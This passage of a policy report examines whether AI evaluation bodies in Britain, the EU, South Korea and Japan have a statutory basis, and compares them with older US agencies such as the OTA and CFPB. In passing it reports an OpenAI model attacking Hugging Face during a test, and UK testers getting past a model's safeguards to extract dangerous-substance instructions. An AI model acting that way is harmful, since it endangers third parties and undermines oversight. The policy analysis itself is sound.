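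| Developer agreements | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; access to some new American models interrupted, then regained |
| Publications | Research and test results, some with the US institute | Research and test results | Same, plus a letter to the prime minister |
| Reporting line | Science department | Science department | Cabinet Office |

The renaming changed little beyond the first two rows. Like Lutnick's renaming of the US center, it narrowed the mission and added tasks. But the UK institute kept publishing tests of American models, which the US center largely stopped doing.

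The budget grew under every government. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the £240 million figure without a yearly breakdown. The spending review itself set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and their investment budgets for four. Spread evenly, £240 million would be £60 million to £80 million a year, compared with $10 million a year for the US center.

The £120 million came in October 2026 in a package ahead of the autumn budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards, but gives no period for the funding. The trade association techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute, listed the sum among the budget's highlights in its *Budget Bytes*. Industries rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the office that examines their products,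 and companies might be less keen if the office could block a release.

Narayan gave the staff figure in an October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The figure includes only technical experts, so the total number of staff is presumably higher.

### Why no statute came

Labour did plan a statute. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, made a weaker commitment than the manifesto, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. That November Kyle said the law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

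The bill never appeared. In 2025 ministers delayed it, planning a broader bill that would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Press reports attributed the delay partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. In May 2026, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) named 27 bills, none of which was an AI bill.

By then ministers had settled on regulating most AI through existing regulators instead. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by the existing expert regulators, and did not mention the institute. In October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave nearly the same answer, adding that data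 protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told the House of Commons a week after the 2026 King's Speech that the government relied on the institute, a growing private industry of AI auditors, and regulation at the point of use.

The reasoning is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A new AI regulator would have to learn what a medicines regulator already knows about what a wrong dose does to a patient.

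But some risks arise before anybody uses a model in a particular sector. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during a test, when it had no users in any sector. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen may not fall under any sector regulator either. The ministers' answer is weakest on these risks, which are the ones the institute studies.

The government became more open to binding rules as such incidents increased. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that binding rules could follow if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting people, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. In October he promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.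 Those amendments would not give the institute a legal basis.

Some backbenchers want to go much further. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a bill introduced in September by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by an AI system's ability to neutralize or get around human authorities. Backbench bills seldom become law without the government's support.

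### The case for leaving it without a statute

The strongest argument for operating the institute without a statute is speed. Sunak's government had an institute running within months, while the bill Labour promised in 2024 had still not appeared in late 2026.

The institute can also change direction quickly. Kyle created the criminal misuse team in the same statement that explained the new name. In October 2026 Narayan gave the institute a role in international technical standards and in working out how to contain incidents with AI agents. Parliament might have needed a year to make either change. A list of duties written into law can also go out of date, and the one in H.R. 9363 began to do so within a month.

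The institute also has the trust of developers. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, 2026, the minister said it got early access to models because developers respected it. It was one of only a handful of organizations that had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A company can let researchers look for the worst flaws in an unfinished model when they have no power to punish the company. If they could block the release, the company's lawyers would probably want to control what they saw.

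The weakest argument against a statute is that it would hurt hiring. Researchers with offers from AI companies may prefer a laboratory that publishes to an inspectorate that does paperwork, but a statute need not turn a laboratory into an inspectorate. H.R. 9363 would loosen the US center's hiring rules.

Any British law would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there late or not at all.

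### The replies

Critics answer that the institute has access only as long as companies are willing to grant it. In the June debate a peer pointed out that the institute had found ways around Fable's safeguards before launch, including flaws that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister did not dispute this account, though neither of them said whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before release. She said the institute and the NCSC had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

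A more serious failure came in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed part of this in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

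Ministers spent weeks talking to the US government and the companies, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country that depends on foreign technology has to be realistic about how long any such arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

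This episode is weaker evidence for a statute than it seems. It was the American government's goodwill that failed, and a British legal power to require access would have left the companies caught between two governments. They would most likely have obeyed their own. The power would be more useful against a developer that wanted to avoid a bad evaluation result before a launch.

Critics also point out that one minister can close the institute. Its reputation makes that unlikely for now, but a similar British body has been downgraded. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018 to advise on AI, and the government planned to establish it in law but never introduced a bill. Ministers disbanded its advisory board in 2023, and in 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, an ordinary team in the science department.

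Parliament also has only loose control over the institute. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff. The meeting went unconfirmed for almost two months, and the date eventually set fell in a recess. The committee's chair, the Labour member Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). The institute gave evidence on October 13, alongside senior officials who, by Byrne's account in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

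Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of a power to stop a dangerous one, and of any duty to report incidents. The institute's own legal basis is not one of the ten.

The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This would ease much of the worry about trust, because the institute's researchers would still have no power to punish anybody. Developers might still hold back if they knew findings would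 go straight to the regulator, so the law would have to settle what the institute and the regulator may share.

Parliament could also pass a much shorter act that establishes the institute, gives it a broad purpose and requires a yearly report, without granting it any power over companies. Most of the case for flexibility does not apply to such an act, because speed mattered when the institute was new and a broad purpose would leave it free to change its work. The remaining objection is political, since even a short bill can attract other disputes on its way through Parliament. American bills did so over preemption, and a British bill could easily do so over copyright.

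Narayan's own example supports the critics. In his October speech, he argued that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws, and praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws, he said, had achieved little without people to enforce them. But Parliament created the inspectorate by statute, and the act gave inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

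### What explains its standing

Money clearly matters to continuity, since the institute could not run its tests without well-paid researchers and a lot of computing power. But the budget does not explain why two parties chose to fund the institute, and the £240 million came after it had already built a reputation.

Companies find the tests useful because the institute's staff are skilled. Hogarth's warning about reorganizations implies that these staff are also the asset a government could lose fastest.

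The institute's ties to the security services help get its findings used. The NCSC can turn a test result into advice that companies and government departments will follow, and it and the institute published joint guidance on preparing cyber defenses for frontier AI. The ties do less to explain the institute's access to models. It was testing unreleased American models in 2024, before the renaming brought it closer to the security services, and it lost access to some in 2026 despite these ties.

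Cross-party support probably best explains why the institute survived with about as much continuity as a statute could have provided. In the June debate a peer praised it as a body that Sunak had set up and the present government supported, and the minister welcomed the point. The committee that called the institute's work "invaluable" has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Labour kept a chair whom the Conservatives had appointed, and Sunak's former adviser eventually became director.

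Consensus also seems to have sustained the institute while Burnham had little interest in AI. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called AI a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office, but he still moved the institute closer to himself.

By the end of November, Burnham was getting advice directly from the institute. De Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell had briefed him on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which he asked them to publish. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also alarmed him. He told members of Parliament that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he also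 offered the institute's evaluations to companies and its expertise to other countries.

The four explanations are hard to separate because they have all applied to the institute at once. A government that wanted to cut the institute would remove several together, since it controls the budget, the staff and the reporting line. The next general election must take place by August 2029, a few months after the day-to-day budgets in the 2025 Spending Review run out.

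## Evaluation bodies named in law: the European Union, South Korea and Japan

The European Union and South Korea, unlike Britain and the United States, have written their evaluation bodies into law. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 but left its institute out of it. A law can name a body and still let a minister close it, so wording such as "shall" or "may" matters a lot. The table sets out what each law guarantees.

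| What a law might secure | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Commission must work "through" it, but can reorganize it | The minister may run it | Not in the 2025 law |
| Tasks | Yes, as duties of the Commission | Yes, mostly research | No |
| Access to models | Yes, with fines for refusal | No | No |
| Money | No fixed sum | The government may fund it | No |
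| Independence | No, it is part of the Commission | No, it is part of a public research institute | No, it is part of a public agency |

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024, while the EU's AI Act was still waiting for final approval. Negotiators had agreed on the Act the month before, and the Commission wanted to start preparing for it as soon as possible (*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024).

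The Commission's decision establishes the Office within the Commission's digital department. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states voted on the decision, so the Commission could revise it alone, and the preamble mentions that it might do so once the Act had passed. A footnote adds that the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category for more separate units such as the one that publishes EU law.

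The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave the Office a firmer legal basis. Under Article 64 (European Commission, *Article 64*), the Commission "shall develop" the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office". Removing this duty would take a new law that both the Parliament and the member states accept.

But the Act's definition of the Office weakens this. The definition, shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page, makes the Office "the Commission's function" of helping to apply the Act, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the Office with enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, but leaves the Commission free to organize itself.

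The Act therefore protects the work better than the organization. A future Commission could shrink the Office or move it to another department by changing its own decision, as long as a body called the AI Office kept doing the work. Section 22A of NIST's statute also protects a task rather than an office, but the European task includes enforcing rules against companies.

### How the Commission can test a model

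A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. Companies that offer such models in the EU have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, including documenting how they trained the models. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and its powers to do so began on August 2, 2026.

An investigation would normally start with a request for documents or other information under Article 91. If the response doesn't show whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", and an alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft.

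The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. If the tests find a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though it can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

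Neither the US center nor the UK institute has powers like these. But under the Act, the Commission "may" evaluate models, so it would not obviously break the law if it never tested one. The powers also mostly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so a company could avoid them by keeping a model off the European market. They do not guarantee the early access that the American and British testers got by agreement.

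The Office also does both testing and enforcement, which the UK institute's supporters want to keep separate, so companies may be less open with its testers. But companies cannot simply end the arrangement when a test goes badly.

### Money, staff and the 2026 amendment

The 2024 decision gave the Office no new budget of its own. The digital department was to staff the Office with officials it already employed or could redeploy. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund that runs through 2027, pays for the Office's contract staff and operating costs.

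Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had well over 100 responsibilities but still no head for its safety unit. It attributed the hiring problems to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to represent all the member states. The decision had given the Office the task of developing benchmarks and other tools for evaluating the largest models, which requires the specialists who are hardest to recruit on those terms. The Office could get some help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research center that the decision names as a partner in testing.

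In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, National Law Review reported. It kept the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for testing frontier models.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment also sought to make the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Act already let the Office supervise these systems, but alongside national authorities. The change would suit the large American developers, whose chatbots run on their own models, because they would deal with one authority instead of up to 27. It would also give an understaffed office more work.

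The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. The Trump administration has objected to European rules for American technology companies, so a finding against an American model would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. Article 64 does not protect the testers from pressure over such a finding.

The Office has not yet faced a Commission that opposed its purpose. Thierry Breton, who signed the 2024 decision as commissioner, resigned that September, and a new Commission took office in December. But Ursula von der Leyen remained president, and the Office continued under a new commissioner.

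### South Korea: an institute the minister may run

South Korea also opened its AI safety institute before it had a law. The institute began work in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, on November 27, 2024, following up on the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body.

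The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that ETRI had lent the institute eight people and that the institute planned to have about 30, compared with about 130 at its UK counterpart. Kim, the institute's first director, stressed that it was not a regulatory agency.

Six days after the institute opened, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on December 14 and passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, while the crisis continued. The act took effect on January 22, 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the government's preparations during 2025 insufficient, but one part, the institute, already existed.

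English accounts often give the impression that the act itself creates the institute. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, introduces the act as a law that "establishes an AI safety research institute". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Article 12 similarly.

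But Article 12 leaves the institute to the science minister's discretion. The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary published in Vietnam, translates the key phrase as "may establish". The Korean verb is closer to "may operate", which makes sense for a body that was already open. Under either translation, the minister could close the institute without breaking the act.

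The government also "may provide funding" for the institute but does not have to. The details are in a decree, which the government can amend without going back to the Assembly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* (2025) notes that the draft decree covered how the government designates and operates the institute.

A permission still settles any doubt about whether the ministry can legally run such a body, and makes budget requests easier. It also gives the institute a public list of tasks, so critics can point to work it has stopped doing. H.R. 9363 would go further by requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish the US center, although only for five years.

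### What the Korean institute can test

Article 12 gives the institute mostly research tasks, including analyzing risks, studying standards and methods for assessing safety, researching safety technology and cooperating with other countries. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page also lists evaluation and the response to AI risks in national security. The institute can test models that are publicly available or that a company agrees to provide, but Article 12 does not require any company to provide a model.

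The science ministry has more power than the institute. According to ITIF, the ministry can demand data, inspect a company's premises if it suspects a violation, and order the company to correct the problem. The institute could help the ministry interpret its findings. The largest fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. Anyone who leaks company secrets learned through work under the act faces up to three years in prison or a fine of the same size. This penalty for leaks may do more than the fines for ignoring orders to make companies comfortable about sharing information.

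ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test models already in use, particularly in high-impact fields, track failures and publish its findings. It supports this expanded role even though it is generally critical of the act's rules for companies. It wants to remove the extra safety duties that apply above a set amount of training computation, arguing that computation predicts risk poorly, and it considers testing a better substitute. The case for testing a model's actual behavior is good, but ITIF's proposal would miss risks that arise before release, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

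### A new president and a new name

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, became president in June. The institute kept its name and its place in ETRI, and in the spring of 2026 it was still recruiting through ETRI's website. The law cannot have protected it, because Article 12 did not take effect until more than seven months after Lee took office. Bipartisan support probably mattered more, as in Britain, since members of both main parties had voted for the act.

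Lee's priorities were more visible in regulation and spending. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that his ministry promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before it imposed fines. ITIF put the government's 2026 AI budget at 10.1 trillion won, more than three times the 2025 figure, but gave no figure for the institute's share.

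The Assembly amended the act in December 2025, before it took effect. Digital Today reported that the changes call for public bodies to give AI products priority consideration when buying, and create a legal basis for a new AI research institute. The amended text, issued under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), covers the new research institutes in their own articles and keeps the heading "AI Safety Institute" for Article 12. Lee's government therefore promoted AI by adding a separate organization, whereas Lutnick gave the US center competitive duties in addition to its testing.

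The same amendment shows that a name in law does not always stop a government from renaming a body. The original act called the president's AI panel the National AI Committee. The government renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee by presidential decree in September 2025, and the Assembly put the new name into the act less than four months later. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) described this as codifying a rebranding already announced by the government.

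Lee's party had a majority in the Assembly, so having the name in law did little to delay changing it. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote threshold would make such a change much harder.

### Japan: a law without the institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. In 2024, Yoo, Noh and colleagues at a South Korean software policy institute described how Britain, the United States and Japan had agreed to cooperate on testing frameworks and standards and to exchange information and staff.

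The Japanese institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also works on cybersecurity. The agency's statute, which is decades older than the institute, gives the institute a legal employer and a place to work but does not require the agency to keep testing AI. The government could close the institute without changing the agency.

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but the law does not set up the institute. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters in a chapter of ten articles and provides for a national AI plan. The prime minister leads the Headquarters, and the cabinet ministers are its members. The law relies on guidance and cooperation, with no fines for companies and no power for anyone to test their models.

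The law may still help the institute indirectly. The first national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, called for strengthening the institute. A later cabinet can rewrite a plan more easily than parliament can rewrite a law, but for now the plan gives ministries an official reason to support the institute when they divide up the budget.

The institute kept its name and host when Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida in October 2024 and when Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba a year later. All three prime ministers came from the Liberal Democratic Party, so this was a milder test than the change of ruling party in Britain or South Korea. Still, it suggests that an institute can last for a while without a basis in law if it has a stable host and there is little desire in government to close it.

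### Renaming the international network

The evaluation bodies of the EU, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Britain belong to the international network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* described the Korean institute as a member from the day it opened that month. Members have since run joint tests, including some of AI agents.

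In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work the members share. It probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the US center's name six months earlier. The UK institute had also dropped the word by then, and the EU's member had never called itself an institute.

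The network is not based on a treaty or statute, so its members could rename it by agreement. They did not have to change their own names, and the Korean institute was still calling itself a safety institute the following spring.

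## Older US agencies: how much protection a statute gave

AI evaluation bodies date only from 2023, so nobody yet knows how they fare over decades. Older US agencies, some with a statute and some without, have been through many changes of administration, and political scientists have counted which ones lasted.

### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of how long federal agencies last left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, as Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. The study found that only about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared fifty years later, which seemed to confirm what many scholars then assumed, that government agencies almost never die.

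David Lewis, a political scientist, used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and followed each one year by year until it ended or the period ran out. He counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He counted it as surviving if it was only renamed or was moved whole into a larger agency. By that definition, the US center has survived both its renamings.

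By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59%) had ended. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short account of his work in The Wilson Quarterly, gives 59%.

To find out what raised the risk, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers also use to compare patients' survival:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \cdots}$$

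Here $h_i(t)$ is the risk that agency $i$ ends at age $t$, given that it has lasted that long. The baseline $h_0(t)$ is the same for every agency. Each $x$ represents a fact about the agency or that year's politics. For example, one $x$ is 1 if a statute created the agency and 0 otherwise.

Lewis estimated that an agency created by statute had about half the risk of termination of a similar agency created by the executive branch alone ($\beta = -0.73$, $e^{-0.73} \approx 0.48$). The risk was about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created ($\beta = 0.52$). A statutory agency under a president of the other party was therefore still at slightly lower risk than a non-statutory agency under a president of the same party ($e^{0.52-0.73} \approx 0.81$). The risk was highest, at more than triple, when one party had replaced the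 other in both the White House and Congress.

These results favor codifying the US center, though less strongly than they first appear. Lewis left out research bodies and offices too small for the directory, and a center inside NIST could fall into either group. Congress also tends to write statutes for agencies that many members want, and those would probably last longer anyway. Lewis found that the size of an agency's budget did not explain the difference, but political support is harder to measure.

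Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, sorted 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 by how they began.

| Origin | Agencies | Average years lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 180 | 17.6 |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 |
| Department order | 172 | 12.1 |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 |

The US center belongs in the group of agencies created by department order. The averages count agencies still open in 1997 as if they had closed that year, so they are useful for comparing the four groups but understate how long the agencies lasted.

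Agencies created by reorganization plans fared slightly better than those created by acts of Congress. A president sent such a plan to Congress, and it took effect unless members voted it down. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983. Thirty agencies is a small group, but their record suggests that Congress's consent may matter about as much as the form of that consent.

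An agency can also start without a statute and get one later. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Republicans had rejected the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress considered a law for it, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and Howell and Lewis argue that members had little choice but to keep funding it. H.R. 9363 would also give the center a statute after it had started work, though the center has far fewer supporters outside government than the Peace Corps had.

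Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that politicians have reason to spare agencies they dislike, because they cannot undo the closure and a replacement is expensive. That may help explain why Lutnick redirected the AI Safety Institute instead of closing it. In Britain, ministers tended to end executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and how well an agency met its targets made no measurable difference to its chances of survival. If the same holds for the US center, good test results will not protect it.

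Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warned that presidents could lose the ability to manage the executive branch if the agencies that last longest are also the least open to their direction.

The main dispute over measures of agency survival is about what counts as an ending. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguished the end of an agency from the end of its policy, and one often happens without the other. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. An agency can also keep its name and address but do very little. Lewis's count treats such an agency as a survivor, so individual cases are a better guide to whether surviving agencies still do their work.

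### The Office of Technology Assessment: a law without an agency

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and some of them considered the office slow and unnecessary. The new majority stopped funding it in 1995, and it closed that September. Lewis counts it among the agencies that ended.

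Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act. The act still provides for a director and a bipartisan board, and it lists duties that nobody carries out.

Cutting the office's funding was easier than repealing its statute. Its budget, about $20 million a year, was one item in the bill that funded Congress's own operations, so a president who wanted to save the office would have had to veto the whole bill. Repeal would have needed its own bill, or at least a separate argument. H.R. 9363 would authorize about the same sum for the US center, and Congress could leave that money out of a spending bill just as easily.

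Congress has not revived the office in more than thirty years, although the act is still on the books and Congress would only have to supply money. In 2019 a House spending bill included $6 million to restart the office, but the final law left the money out.

The comparison with the US center is imperfect because the Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress, so a president had little reason to defend it. A president who valued the center could bargain for its funding, while one who disliked it could ask Congress not to fund it, which would take much less effort than a repeal.

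### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: a law that needed lawsuits

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has stronger legal protections than any of the 2026 bills would give the US center. The limit on dismissing its director is gone, but its funding comes from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024.

In early 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director, stopped much of its work and tried to lay off about 90% of its staff. The employees' union sued. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass layoffs because she found that the administration probably had no authority to eliminate, on its own, an agency that Congress had required by law. A divided three-judge appeals panel threw out her injunction, partly because it thought disputes over federal jobs belonged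 in the civil service system, but the full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*, 2026).

By 2026 the bureau had shrunk from 1,723 employees to 1,174, and it proposed to keep about 556. On June 19 the full court refused to let that plan proceed immediately and asked Jackson to reconsider her injunction in light of it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*, 2026). In July the two sides agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to approve the nominee, the banker Brian Johnson, who would decide whether to revive the layoffs (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). By late October the full Senate had not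 voted.

So the courts have still not settled how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created.

Courts have been clearer about the bureau's funding. In November 2025 Justice Department lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", the source of the bureau's funds, meant its profits. The Federal Reserve was losing money at the time, so Vought announced that the bureau had no money to request. District judges Jackson (December 2025), Edward Davila (March 2026) and Ann Aiken (September 25, 2026) all rejected this reading and held that "earnings" means revenue before expenses. Aiken added that Vought's refusal to request funds violated the separation of powers, because Congress controls public money.

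National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that Aiken canceled Vought's decisions and declared them unlawful, but declined to issue an injunction because the fiscal year was almost over. Vought had already requested funds, under protest, after the earlier rulings. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026) describes the ruling less exactly, as an order to request the money.

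In a July 2025 budget law, Congress cut the maximum the bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, which the administration could not do itself.

The administration also weakened the bureau in ways that no court had blocked. In May the bureau said it would reassign all staff to Washington, which was likely to make people resign (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). About 200 of some 450 regional employees left before it shelved the plan in October (National Law Review, 2026, *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*). The bureau's inspector general found its information security program ineffective and blamed this partly on the loss of staff (FedScoop, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*).

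The bureau's output fell further than its staff did. In the year to June 2026, it began one public enforcement action, dropped 16 existing orders against companies and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The bureau's leaders present this as a return to cases with identifiable victims, and a new administration is entitled to change an agency's priorities. But the statute guaranteed little more than an office, a budget and part of a staff, so it did not ensure that the bureau would police lenders as it had before.

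Even this limited protection depended on people willing to sue. The bureau's employees have a union, and 22 attorneys general went to court for the bureau because their states use its complaint data. A center that tests AI models has no similar group to defend it. If an administration emptied it, developers might not object, and a court could decide that a worried researcher had suffered no injury it could remedy. Congress could reduce this problem by specifying who has a right to sue, though presidents would probably object.

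### Renaming by order and by act of Congress

The Obama administration set up the US Digital Service in 2014, inside the White House budget office, after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website. Engineers from technology companies joined for short terms to fix public services. Congress funded it, including $200 million in 2021, but never passed a statute establishing it.

On January 20, 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump signed another order that renamed the United States Digital Service the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS. The new name referred to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The order also moved the agency out of the budget office and gave it the job of modernizing federal technology to make the government more efficient. In February the new managers dismissed about 40 of the original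 employees, and 21 others resigned in protest.

This office arguably ended by Lewis's test, since its name, place and functions all changed, although nobody closed it. If the whole US center moved from NIST to the White House with a new list of duties, its case would be much more like the Digital Service's.

Trump needed an existing office with a budget and access to other agencies, and the Digital Service was easy to reuse because no statute specified its purpose. A president could similarly try to use a testing center's access to unreleased models to press companies over the political views their chatbots express. A statute that limits how the center can use what developers provide would guard against this better than one that protects only the center's name.

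NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards from early in the twentieth century until 1988, when Congress, worried about competition from Japan, renamed it in a large trade law. The law also gave it new work helping American industry, including regional centers to spread better manufacturing methods and a grant program for risky technologies.

The 1988 change went in a similar direction to Lutnick's changes of 2025, which also put competitiveness beside technical work. But both chambers of Congress had to agree to the 1988 change, and no later Commerce Secretary could reverse it alone. The name has lasted through seven changes of president.

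The duties that came with it have fared less well. Congress abolished the grant program in 2007 and stopped funding its replacement a few years later. The manufacturing centers still exist, but in April 2025 the Trump administration told ten of them that it would not renew their funding, then reversed the decision within weeks. NIST's older job of keeping the country's measurements consistent has never been in comparable danger, probably because industry depends on it every day, whatever the law provides.

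### How a sunset works in practice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Both parties and business supported the law, so renewal should have been easy.

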